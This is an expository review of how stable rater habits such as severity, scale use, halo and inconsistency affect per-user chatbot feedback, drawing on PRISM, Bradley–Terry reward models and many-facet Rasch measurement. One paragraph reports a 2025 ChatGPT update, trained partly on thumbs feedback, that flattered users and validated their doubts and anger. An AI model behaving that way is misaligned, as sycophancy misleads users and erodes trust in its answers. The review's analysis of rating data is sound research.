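# Modeling stable rater traits in per-user feedback for personalized language models

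## What is a rater trait, and where does it enter chat feedback?

A rater trait is a lasting tendency in how a person gives ratings, whatever that person is rating. For example, some people consistently give low ratings, and others rarely leave the middle of the scale. Psychologists and testing specialists have studied such tendencies for about a century, mostly in people who judge the work or character of others. They matter for artificial intelligence because developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and a growing line of research fits part of the model to each user's own ratings. A rater's habits might average out over thousands of raters, but they can't when one person supplies all the data.

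Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, both want short, correct answers. Each asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle, gets the same reply, and finds that it works. Ana rates it 85 out of 100 and Ben rates it 55. A system that adapts to each user has to interpret the 30-point gap. If it treats the gap as a difference in taste when Ben is just a harsher rater, it will start changing answers that were fine, perhaps making them longer or warmer. But if Ben did dislike the reply and the system attributes his rating to harshness, he will keep getting replies he dislikes.

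Researchers have interpreted such gaps both ways, even in the same data, a public collection of chat ratings called PRISM. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) notes that one answer can score 85 from one person and 40 from another, and treats this as a sign of how much preferences differ between people. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) starts instead from differences in how people use the 0–100 scale. Some compress it, some stretch it, and some have a different baseline. Both readings are reasonable, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

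### How users give feedback

The thumb buttons under a reply are the simplest form of feedback. Each press records one of two values, and a user who presses neither button records nothing. OpenAI uses thumbs from ChatGPT, along with side-by-side comparisons, to judge trial versions of its models. In April 2025 it also used them in training as an additional reward signal. The update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the thumbs probably contributed to this behavior, because user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. The episode suggests that thumbs can affect how a deployed model behaves, although it concerns what users reward in aggregate rather than how they differ from one another.

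A rating on a scale records more than a choice of the best answer. PRISM's participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software stored its position as a number from 1 to 100. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) contrasts PRISM with Community Alignment, a dataset in which users only mark their favorite of four answers. Four distinct ratings put all six pairs of answers in order, while a single favorite settles only three pairs and leaves the order of the other three answers unknown. Researchers can convert ratings into a ranking but can't recover ratings from a ranking, which is one reason Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) chose the slider in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

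Some researchers also ask for ratings of separate qualities. For a set of news summaries that OpenAI released, 15 trained raters scored content coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a 7-point scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) later reanalyzed those scores with methods from educational testing.

### From feedback to a chat model

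Developers usually train a chat model on feedback in three steps, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, they collect comparisons or ratings of answers. Next, they train a separate reward model to predict how much people will like an answer. Finally, they have the chat model write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

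Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores that the reward model gives to two answers to the same prompt. The chance that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Slider ratings can also be treated as choices. If a user gave A 85 and B 55, the pair counts as a choice of A, and the plain version of the model doesn't use the size of the gap.

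The formula has no term for the person who chose. Raj notes that the standard method pools everyone's feedback and drops the label showing who gave it, so it fits an average rater who may resemble nobody. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method assumes that each person has a preference about the answer, that the task captures this preference, and that combining many people's responses recovers the truth where they disagree. Rater traits mostly threaten the second assumption, because Ben may know exactly what he wants and still use the rating scale differently from other people.

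Developers can personalize a model by describing the user in the prompt or by learning about the user from their feedback. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that has a small block of numbers for each user, called a user embedding, in addition to the weights all users share. The system places this embedding before the user's prompt, and training adjusts it together with the shared weights. The training objective combines how well the model fits a user's choices when using that user's own embedding and how well it fits the same choices when using a generic embedding, which also serves new users.

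Raj's method is much simpler. It leaves the reward model alone and gives each user two numbers, a slope and an offset:

rating = user slope × reward score + user offset + noise

If Ana and Ben both have a slope of 10, but Ana's offset is 65 and Ben's is 35, a reward score of 2 becomes a rating of 85 for Ana and 55 for Ben. The slope and offset change how the system interprets Ben's ratings, while the embedding changes which answers he gets. His 55 belongs in the offset if it reflects harshness, or in something like the embedding if it reflects taste. A single rating isn't enough to tell which.

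### The traits

**Severity** is a tendency to give lower ratings than other people to answers of the same quality; leniency is the opposite. If Ben rates recipes, cover letters and computer code all about 30 points below Ana, and the answers are equally good for both of them, Ben is severe. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that two AI models of identical quality may get different ratings because one had a harsher rater. Testing specialists estimate severity with statistical tools such as the many-facet Rasch model. Large testing companies also try to prevent it by training their raters on a common scoring guide. Some research finds few large rater effects among raters trained this way, but ordinary chatbot users have no training or scoring guide.

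**Scale use** concerns the spread of a person's ratings rather than their level. A rater who shows centrality keeps to the middle of the scale, such as 3, 4 and 5 on a 7-point scale, and a rater who shows extremity uses the ends. One user might give 60 to the best reply of the week and 45 to the worst, while another who agrees about which is better gives them 100 and 5. Centrality makes real differences hard to see, and extremity exaggerates them. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found spikes at 1, 50 and 100. The interface probably explains part of this, since a slider left untouched records a 50, so not every odd pattern in the scores reflects a rater trait.

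**Halo** means similar scores on separate qualities. Suppose a user likes the warm tone of a reply about a historical battle and rates it 90 for fluency, 90 for helpfulness and 90 for factual accuracy, although the date is wrong. This halo is illusory because the user's overall impression caused the accuracy score. It would be true halo if the reply really were fluent, helpful and accurate, as good replies often are. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) traces the idea that a global impression can color ratings of specific attributes to work by the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. Ratings for fluency, factuality and helpfulness correlate strongly in PRISM, but that correlation by itself is compatible with either kind of halo.

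**Inconsistency**, as a trait of one rater, is a tendency to rate the same thing differently on different occasions. (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use the word for disagreement between raters.) Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who had typed "Hello" three times, received the same stock greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. Such cases would be evidence of a trait only if some people's ratings scattered this much month after month while other people's did not.

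### Preference, habit and passing state

Ben's 55 could reflect a preference. Perhaps he wanted exact quantities of vinegar and water and the reply gave none, in which case he should rate replies higher when they contain quantities. The score could also reflect a lasting habit of giving 55 to anything adequate, on every topic, and changing the answers would not change that habit. Or Ben may have been tired, or may have just read three useless replies, and would have rated the same text 80 on another day.

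A system should change its answers when a rating reflects the user's preference, but if the rating reflects a habit, it should keep the answers the same and interpret the score differently. Neither change is needed for a passing state, though the system should be somewhat cautious about relying on a single rating.

A rating habit, unlike a preference, does not depend on what the answer contains. This is hard to check in practice because an analyst sees only ratings, and the answers being rated also vary in quality. How long a tendency lasts does not separate the two, since both can persist for years and preferences can also change. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy give the example of a user who first wants concise answers and later prefers detailed explanations, but cares about factual accuracy as much as before.

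Two further cases fit the scheme poorly. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people sometimes have no settled preference. People may form a judgment on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so that the neutral answer about Kanye West looks balanced at one moment and evasive at another. Or they may have no view at all and rate only because the task requires it. In the data, both cases would look much like a passing state, although the user's mood doesn't cause them.

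The other awkward case is a lasting difference in how people interpret a question. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them twice will not reveal the difference. This is not a difference in severity, and it is not quite a difference in preference either, because both people might want the same answer and disagree only about whether to call it helpful.

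### The PRISM dataset

Sorting ratings in this way requires many ratings from the same person and an ID that links them. Without the ID, a 55 from a severe user who was pleased can't be told apart from a 55 from a lenient user who was disappointed, and nobody can compute a user's average or compare it with another's. Much of the older public data lacks such IDs. Kirk and colleagues count limited information about annotators, including missing IDs, among the gaps that PRISM was meant to fill. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's comparison of datasets lists Anthropic's early HH collection of preference pairs as lacking user identity, and Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between models, as lacking persistent user IDs.

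This is a little too strong for Chatbot Arena. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a release with per-user preference labels for 33,000 conversations from 13,383 people. That is about two and a half conversations each, which is very little for estimating anyone's habits. After filters that required, among other things, at least five preference pairs per user, 131 people remained, with a median of 7 pairs. The same filters left 723 people from PRISM, with a median of 22.

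Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for PRISM through Prolific, a platform for paid research tasks. All of them filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, and 1,396 went on to talk to chatbots. A pseudonymous ID links each person's survey to all of their ratings. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two touching on the participant's values, and two about something controversial.

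Participants wrote their own opening prompts. Up to four models, drawn from a set of 21, answered each one, and the participant rated every answer on the slider. The interface hid the slider's number to prevent anchoring. The highest-rated model then stayed for the rest of the conversation and gave two answers at each turn. Afterwards, participants returned to the top-rated opening answer and rated it on seven qualities: fluency, factuality, helpfulness, safety, creativity, diversity and fit with their values. They also rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice. Any discussion of halo should take into account that participants gave these quality ratings only to answers they had already rated highest, and only after a whole conversation with the model.

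Chen and colleagues count a median of 6 conversations per person and a maximum of 7. Their cleaned sample has 29,347 ratings of opening answers, or about 21 per participant. Within a conversation, the highest and lowest ratings are typically 52 points apart. Severity lowers all of a person's ratings together, so it cannot produce this spread. Participants were clearly also responding to differences between answers.

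Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines about what makes a good answer because they wanted subjective judgments. This leaves plenty of room for rating habits. They caution that scores on such a scale are less comparable between people than rankings, and suggest that, in hindsight, it might have been better to have participants rank the answers or to collect both ratings and rankings.

PRISM is a poor record of long-term use. In late 2023, participants spent an average of 70 minutes on the survey and conversations combined, and were paid £9 an hour. They were crowdworkers, 99% of the text is in English, and the instructions steered most conversations toward values and controversy. The researchers also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer (the actual average was 89), so the data are weak evidence of how people rate the long answers that chatbots ordinarily give. Incentives may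 also have differed, and Kirk and colleagues cannot rule out that some participants rated a bad model highly because an offensive one was more fun to talk to.

The short time span is the most serious limitation for studying rater traits. Someone who was irritable for that one hour can give the same scores as someone who is always severe. More ratings from the same sitting would not help, because the mood would affect those too. Telling the two apart requires ratings from other days, which don't exist for most of PRISM's participants, although the PRISM-X study brought 530 of them back two years later.

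## How do measurement models separate severity from quality?

Testing organizations face a version of the Ana and Ben problem whenever two people mark the same essay and disagree. Their main statistical tool for it is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre set out in 1989. A facet is anything that systematically affects a rating, such as the essay, the rater or the scoring criterion. The model jointly estimates a separate number for each essay, rater and criterion. For chatbot feedback, answers take the place of essays.

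### The terms of the model

The model describes how likely a rater is to give one score rather than the score just below it:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − step threshold

P_k is the chance of giving score k, and P_(k−1) is the chance of giving the next lower score. Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to get a high score on a given criterion, which may be harder for accuracy than for fluency, for example. The step threshold is how hard it is to move up to a score from the one below. Moving from "good" to "excellent" may be harder than moving from "poor" to "fair". All the terms are measured in logits. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 2.7, as a one-point lead does in the Bradley–Terry model.

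Take a scale of 0, 1 and 2, with thresholds of −1 for the step from 0 to 1 and +1 for the step from 1 to 2. Let an answer have quality 1, and set criterion difficulty to 0. For a lenient rater with severity −1, quality minus severity is 2. The log-odds are then 2 − (−1) = 3 for the first step and 2 − 1 = 1 for the second. To get probabilities, give the score 0 a weight of 1, the score 1 a weight of e^3 (about 20.1), and the score 2 a weight of e^(3+1) (about 54.6), and divide each weight by their sum. The same calculation for three raters gives:

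| Rater severity | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 1% | 27% | 72% | 1.71 |
| 0 (average) | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.40 |
| +1 (severe) | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1.00 |

All three raters saw the same answer, so the difference between 1.71 and 1.00 is entirely due to severity. In practice, an analyst has only the ratings and uses software to find the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that fit them best. The analyst can then report a "fair score", the score expected from a rater of average severity, which is 1.40 here.

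In this model, the effect of a rater's severity on the rating depends on the answer's quality. If the quality were 4 instead of 1, the lenient rater would average 1.98 and the severe one 1.88, a gap of only 0.10, because both would be close to the top of the scale. By contrast, the user offset in Raj's formula subtracts the same number of points from a harsh user's rating of every answer.

In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes applied the model to essays from a test of German as a foreign language. Two of 18 raters scored each essay on three criteria, using a four-level scale. All 18 had been extensively trained, but their severities still ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits, about a third as wide as the range of the examinees' proficiency. One strong examinee happened to get the two harshest raters and received an average of 4.33, which rounds to level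 4. The examinee's fair score was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. Using fair scores would have changed the final level of 53 examinees, or 17.3% of the sample.

Raw averages would have hidden some of these differences. Two raters had almost the same average, 3.45 and 3.48, but the first had marked better essays. After adjustment for the essays they received, their averages were 3.15 and 3.94, and their severities were nearly three logits apart. A chatbot user's average rating has the same weakness, because it depends on both the quality of the answers the user received and how the user rates.

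### Raters who use the scale differently

The basic model assumes that all raters use the steps of the scale in the same way. To capture differences in scale use, an analyst can give each rater a separate set of thresholds. Each rater's thresholds must average zero, because raising them all by the same amount would have the same effect as raising the rater's severity.

Suppose a third user, Carla, has average severity but thresholds of −3 and +3. She gives the answer of quality 1 a score of 1 about 87% of the time, compared with 47% for a rater with thresholds of −1 and +1. Wide thresholds produce centrality because an answer has to be very bad or very good to move Carla off the middle score, while narrow thresholds produce extremity. The spread of a rater's thresholds can therefore measure scale use separately from severity.

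Estimating separate thresholds for each rater requires more data, because each rater has to use each category often enough. Eckes cites a rule of thumb of at least 30 ratings for each rater or other element, and at least 10 for each category of the scale. PRISM's participants each gave about 21 opening ratings on a 100-point slider, so an analyst would have to merge the slider positions into a few broad categories, and the thresholds would still be rough.

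Raters may also differ in how sharply they discriminate between good and bad answers. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, consider it unrealistic to assume that all raters are equally consistent. In generalized models like theirs, a multiplier applies to the whole right-hand side of the equation:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = discrimination × (quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − step threshold)

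A rater with a discrimination of 1, thresholds of −1 and +1 and average severity gives an average of 1.40 to an answer of quality 1 and 0.60 to an answer of quality −1. If discrimination falls to 0.25, the averages become 1.15 and 0.85. Carla's averages for the same two answers are similar, at 1.10 and 0.90, but her ratings are less scattered. She almost always gives a 1, while the low-discrimination rater gives the better answer a 0 about 23% of the time and splits the rest equally between 1 and 2. A small user slope in Raj's formula could also come from either kind of user, and an analyst would have to look at the scatter around the line to tell which.

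Versions of the model differ in where they place the multiplier. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) describes one that multiplies only the quality and caps a rater's discrimination at 1. Without a cap, one rater could appear to supply 100 times as much information as another, which would make the estimates unstable. That risk seems larger for chatbot users because some leave very few ratings.

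### Severity toward particular answers

The model can also include a term for a rater's reaction to a particular object. In Mignemi and colleagues' version, this term averages zero across everything a rater scores, and the less it varies, the more consistent the rater's severity is. Eckes tested for such reactions among the essay raters and found substantial deviations in about 4% of rater-examinee pairings. In one, a rater gave an examinee 12 points across the three criteria when the model predicted 9.1. Deviations were more common in pairings of raters with criteria, at 18.5%. Many raters were harsher on one criterion and milder on another, so a single severity number was only an approximation even for trained raters.

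An examination board treats a rater's unusual reaction to one essay as bias, but the developer of a personalized chatbot may want to learn it, because Ben liking an answer more than its general quality would predict is part of his preference. The model can represent both severity and preference. It counts any tendency that affects all of Ben's ratings equally as severity, and only a tendency that affects some ratings and not others can count as preference. If all the chatbot's answers are long and Ben dislikes them for their length, the model will count his dislike as severity. Ben would have to rate some short answers for the model to separate the two.

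### Should the data fit the model?

The models with thresholds and multipliers belong to item response theory, a family of models that relate answers or ratings to an unobserved quantity such as ability or quality. The Rasch tradition is a stricter school with its own view of what to do when the data don't fit the model.

The main Rasch argument is that comparisons between answers should not depend on the rater, a property called measurement invariance. Suppose one rater scores answers A and B on the same criterion. In the basic model, the log-odds for any given step differ between the two answers by exactly quality(A) − quality(B). The rater's severity cancels out, so every rater's ratings imply the same distance between A and B. Separate thresholds for each rater also cancel out, which is why Rasch analysts can accept them. Discrimination multipliers don't cancel out, so if they differ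 between raters, the apparent distance between A and B depends on who did the rating. Eckes places models with discrimination parameters outside the Rasch family and concludes that they lack measurement invariance.

Rasch analysts therefore test whether the data fit the model instead of enlarging the model to fit the data. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the quality being measured. Analysts check each rater with fit statistics, which average the squared differences between actual and expected ratings, scaled so that the expected value is 1. By a common guideline, values from 0.5 to 1.5 are acceptable. Higher values suggest erratic ratings, and lower values suggest ratings that vary less than the model predicts, which can be a sign of centrality or halo. Eckes's raters differed greatly in severity, but all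 fell within that range, so each was harsh or mild in a fairly consistent way.

The case for enlarging the model is that some raters distinguish levels of quality much better than others. The basic model weights their ratings too equally, which makes its estimates of quality worse. The enlarged model can also account for other differences the basic one leaves out, such as rating habits that drift over time. However, it needs more data, and its estimates are harder to interpret.

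The choice partly depends on what an organization can do about a rater whose ratings don't fit the model. A testing company can retrain the rater or stop using the scores. A chatbot company can't reasonably retrain a customer, and if it discards the customer's ratings, it can't use them to personalize the model. The wider models therefore seem more practical for chat feedback, provided that users give enough ratings to estimate the extra terms. But neither side of the dispute designed its standard models for people who want different things. Both usually start from a single quality scale for all raters.

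### Why ratings must overlap

Because the model's equation contains only differences, it cannot separate severity from quality when raters have no answers in common. Suppose Ana rates 50 answers and Ben rates 50 others. If Ben's severity and the quality of every answer he rated were both 2 logits higher, quality minus severity would be the same for each of his ratings, and the model would predict the same data. Ben could be a harsh rater who saw good answers or an average rater who saw mediocre ones. More ratings of the same kind would not settle which, so the difference between Ben's severity and Ana's is not identified.

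If Ana and Ben also both rate a 101st answer, Ben's severity and the quality of the answers he rated can no longer both rise by 2 logits without changing the predicted ratings. The shared answer has a single quality, so raising it for Ben also raises it for Ana and changes her predicted rating. This shared answer, called a link, puts both raters and all 101 answers on one scale.

Links between raters can be indirect. If Ana and Carla rate some of the same answers, and Carla and Ben rate others in common, all three raters can be compared. Eckes shows that the pattern of overlap can matter more than the number of ratings. In one of his designs, four raters each score only three or four of ten examinees, but all four score the tenth examinee, which connects the data. Another design has more ratings, but the raters are split into two pairs with no examinees in common, so severities in one pair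 can't be compared with those in the other.

In the essay data, one of the 18 raters was assigned two extra essays from the pile of each of the other 17. Without that person, the raters would have split into three unconnected groups. Estimates based on fewer ratings were also less certain. The standard errors for rater severity ranged from 0.15 logits, for a rater with 204 ratings, to 0.30, for one with 60. Individual examinees, with six ratings each, had standard errors of around 0.8. If only one or two answers connect two raters, errors in those ratings carry over into the comparison of their severities and leave it very uncertain.

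Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend collecting three to five ratings of each AI output and ensuring that groups of raters overlap. Trained raters can work through an assigned list, but private chats have no such overlap by default because each user rates only the answers written for them.

### OpenAI's summarization ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the model on OpenAI's news summaries, using 6,312 ratings by the 15 raters. The summaries cover 639 articles and come from 19 systems, which include trained models, human-written summaries and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences.

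Agreement was modest on the 371 summaries that at least two people had rated. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for factual accuracy. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The values were low partly because raters often gave the top score of 7. Raters gave identical scores for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but when most scores are high, chance alone produces many matches.

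The version of the model that they used gives each rater a severity and a separate set of thresholds. Three raters were mostly lenient and three mostly severe. One of the severe raters, known as R10, also had very widely spaced thresholds for many of the systems, which indicates centrality. (In one sentence, the paper links avoidance of the extreme categories to narrow spacing, but its own index runs the other way, as in Carla's case.)

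The adjustment changed the ranking of the systems considerably. Among the trained models, T5, with 11 billion parameters, had the highest raw average, followed by a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human-written news summaries and a model of the same size trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, the latter and a 1.3-billion-parameter model also trained with human feedback outranked everything else, including the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent how the systems compare, because some systems had lenient raters and others had harsh ones.

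That conclusion depends on all the adjusted scores being on one scale, and it isn't clear that they are. The researchers fitted a separate model for each system, and the paper describes no step that links the 19 sets of estimates. Each fit has to set its own zero point. Suppose two raters of severity +1 scored system X, two raters of severity −1 scored system Y, and every summary had quality 1. If each fit sets the average severity of its own raters to 0, the summaries from X come out at 0 and those from Y at 2, so the adjustment removes none of the bias. If each fit instead sets average quality to 0, the two systems get the same average whatever their actual quality.

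Another reason for doubt is that most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on. This largely protects the raw averages, since a harsh rater lowers every system's scores by a similar amount. Severity could reorder the systems only if the missing ratings were unevenly distributed or if raters were harsher toward some systems than others. The same rater's estimated severity did vary between systems, but unlinked zero points could produce some of that variation. Part of the reordering also had a different source, since the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model had already moved from third to second place in a simpler analysis with no rater terms.

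Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to add the systems as a facet in a single model, but could not estimate the model because of identification problems. One possible reason is that each summary belongs to only one system. Raising a system's value and lowering the quality of all its summaries by the same amount would then leave the predicted ratings unchanged. If that is the obstacle, they could drop the system facet, fit one model to all the ratings with one severity per rater, and average the quality estimates for each system afterward.

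Other researchers have linked separate fits or made only comparisons that don't need a link. Before comparing a scale based on human ratings with one based on language models' ratings, Sachdeva and Boudol shifted one scale so that a shared question had the same difficulty on both. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one model to ratings by eight people and another to ratings by 17 language models, all of the same 1,600 summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at .37. A correlation does not depend on where either scale has its zero, so this comparison doesn't need a link, unlike the ranking of OpenAI's systems.

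The paper calls its results a "proof-of-concept", and the new ranking is not a sound basis for choosing between systems. The evidence that the raters differed is stronger because rater estimates within a single system share one scale, though some of those estimates are based on few ratings.

### Agreement does not show that a scale works

Developers often judge ratings by how well the raters agree, but Sachdeva and Boudol found a case in which this check would have missed a fault. They had nine language models rate 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, most with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or similar. The models agreed well on whether a comment called for violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .758 in a smaller set of 70 comments (like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance). Yet the thresholds for that question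 were out of order. The thresholds for the questions about dehumanization and genocide were also out of order, although the models agreed less on genocide, at .547.

If we swap the thresholds on the three-point scale, they are out of order. The step from 0 to 1 then has a threshold of +1, and the step from 1 to 2 has a threshold of −1. A score of 1 is more likely than 0 only if quality minus severity is above +1, and more likely than 2 only if it is below −1. Both can't be true at once, so 1 is never the most likely score. Raters can still agree closely on such a scale if they all switch from 0 to 2 at about the same point. But the scale effectively has fewer steps than it appears to, and a middle score gives less information about quality than its position suggests.

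Eckes notes that the measurement model's mathematics does not require thresholds to be in order, so disordered thresholds don't mean that the model has broken down. The problem is also not limited to language models. The genocide question in the hate speech dataset had already been reduced from five answers to two because the five-answer version worked badly for human raters.

### Safety ratings in DICES

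DICES-350, part of the public DICES collection of safety ratings, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The 123 raters were a diverse group, and each judged all 350 conversations. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) analyzed a random sample of five of these raters and 100 of the conversations. The raters had answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations, and one about overall safety.

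Because "yes" meant harm, a severe rater here is less likely to report it. Severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits. The raters' fit statistics were acceptable, so each seemed to apply a fairly steady standard, but pairs of raters gave the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time. "Unsure" was not the most likely answer at any level of harm, which means the thresholds were out of order.

Five raters are too few to show how severity varies across all 123. The questions also appeared to measure more than one kind of harm, so one severity number for each rater may average over different views of bias, misinformation and politics.

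Complete overlap shows that the most severe rater reported less harm than the others in the same conversations, but not why. This person may have noticed the same problems and applied a stricter standard for answering "yes", or may have thought that most of the replies were harmless. Niu and colleagues consider it likely that much of the disagreement reflects legitimate differences in how people perceive harm, which DICES was designed to record. If so, adjusting the scores for severity would remove a difference of opinion that the dataset's creators wanted to keep.

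## Can halo be told apart from real overlap between qualities?

A rater of average severity can still give misleading scores on separate qualities, like the user who rated the warm reply about a battle 90 for accuracy although its date was wrong. If a user's separate scores all repeat a single impression, a developer can learn little from them about which qualities the user values or noticed.

*Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) lists three sources of illusory halo. A rater's general impression may color every score, as with the warm reply. One salient feature may dominate, so a user who notices neat headings also rates the reply as accurate and helpful. Or the rater may fail to distinguish the criteria, perhaps because "helpful" and "informative" mean the same thing to them. *A Test of the Context Dependency of Three Causal Models of Halo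 Rater Error* (Lance, LaPointe and Stewart, 1994) reports that general impressions explained halo best in one test, though the source may vary with the setting. All three sources produce similar scores, but defining the criteria more clearly would mainly help with the last.

### Why correlated scores are weak evidence

The simplest measure of halo is the correlation between a rater's scores on different criteria. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, point out that this correlation mixes illusory halo with any real correlation between the qualities.

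Random error can also hide halo by lowering the correlations between ratings. Suppose two qualities correlate at .8, but half of the variation in each set of ratings is noise. Without any halo, the ratings would correlate at only .4. If halo raises that to .6, the ratings still correlate less than the qualities do, and an analyst who compares the two figures will find "negative" halo. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* supports this kind of explanation with a reanalysis of two earlier studies. In one of them, Murphy and Reynolds's *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), people rated sets of videotapes that varied widely in how much the qualities really overlapped. Only extreme differences in real overlap reliably changed the correlations between ratings.

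Rasch fit statistics are no easier to interpret. According to Eckes and Jin, halo pushes a rater's fit value below 1 when the criteria are about equally difficult and above 1 when their difficulties differ widely.

Murphy and colleagues concluded that "it is impossible to separate true from illusory halo in most field settings". They proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

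A controlled design can better separate halo from real overlap. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (*Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, 2015) had six groups of raters score student essays. Four groups each scored a single quality, one group scored several qualities, and one gave only an overall score. The real overlap between qualities is the same whoever scores the essays, so any extra similarity when one person scores several qualities suggests illusory halo. They found evidence of such halo, and at most two distinguishable factors behind the separate scores. But this design needs many more raters, and it misses halo that all raters share. For example, if neat handwriting impresses every rater, it can raise one group's scores for organization and another group's scores for vocabulary.

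### A model with two classes of raters

Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, try to separate the two kinds of halo using ordinary ratings. Eckes and Jin argue that the 1993 conclusion is therefore too general. In Jin and Chiu's model, each rater belongs to either a normal class or a halo class. Normal raters follow the many-facet Rasch model, with a separate difficulty and set of thresholds for each criterion.

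Halo raters treat all the criteria as one general criterion, so a single difficulty and a single set of thresholds replace the separate ones:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − general difficulty − rater severity − general threshold

The criterion difficulties must average 0, so the general difficulty is also 0. The software estimates each rater's probability of belonging to the halo class, and Jin and Chiu classify a rater as a halo rater if that probability exceeds .5.

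Take an answer of quality 0, raters of average severity, and a scale of 0, 1 and 2 with thresholds of −1 and +1. The model predicts these average scores:

| Difficulty of fluency, helpfulness, accuracy | Class of rater | Fluency | Helpfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 0, +2 | Normal | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| −2, 0, +2 | Halo | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Normal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
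| 0, 0, 0 | Halo | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When accuracy is much harder to score well on than fluency, a normal rater gives lower scores for accuracy, while a halo rater gives both similar scores. When all the criteria are equally difficult, both kinds of rater give the same scores, and no amount of data can separate them. In that case, the model treats similar scores as true halo, meaning real overlap between the qualities.

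The number of rated answers matters because each one adds only a little evidence. With difficulties of −2, 0 and +2, a halo rater gives an answer a 1 on every criterion 19% of the time and a normal rater 4% of the time, a ratio of about 4.7 to 1. Three such answers raise the ratio to over 100 to 1. With difficulties of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, one answer gives a ratio of only 1.11 to 1, and passing 100 to 1 takes 44. In practice it would take more, because the quality of each answer is also uncertain. Additional criteria strengthen the evidence in the same way if their difficulties differ. With only one criterion, its difficulty has to be 0, so the two classes of rater are identical.

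The model defines illusory halo narrowly, as a missing difference between criteria. If a rater always scores fluency a little above accuracy but moves both up and down with her overall impression, the model would tend to class her as normal. It could also class someone as a halo rater just because he sincerely holds accuracy and fluency to the same standard. Because the model gives each answer a single quality, it cannot represent an answer that is fluent but false. And if nearly all raters share the same halo, the criteria will look equally difficult, and the model will treat the shared error as real overlap.

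### Results for simulated and real raters

Eckes and Jin report that the model put over 99% of raters in the right class in Jin and Chiu's simulation. Accuracy depended on each rater scoring enough people's work, and it rose with the number of criteria. The simulation is good evidence that the method works when raters fall into the two classes, but it can't show that real raters do. Jin and Chiu also applied the model to three real datasets and found illusory halo even among experienced raters, though less of it when there were more criteria.

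Eckes and Jin tried it on two sets of essays from the test of German as a foreign language. The first was the set described earlier, in which 18 raters scored 307 examinees on three criteria. In the second, 12 raters scored 206 examinees on nine criteria, and each rater scored about 30 essays. The mixture model fitted both sets adequately, but no better than the plain Rasch model. On one index of fit, where lower is better, the plain model scored 5,869.6 on the second dataset and the mixture model 5,881.7. (The paper's text attributes this gap to the first dataset, but its tables show it in the second.)

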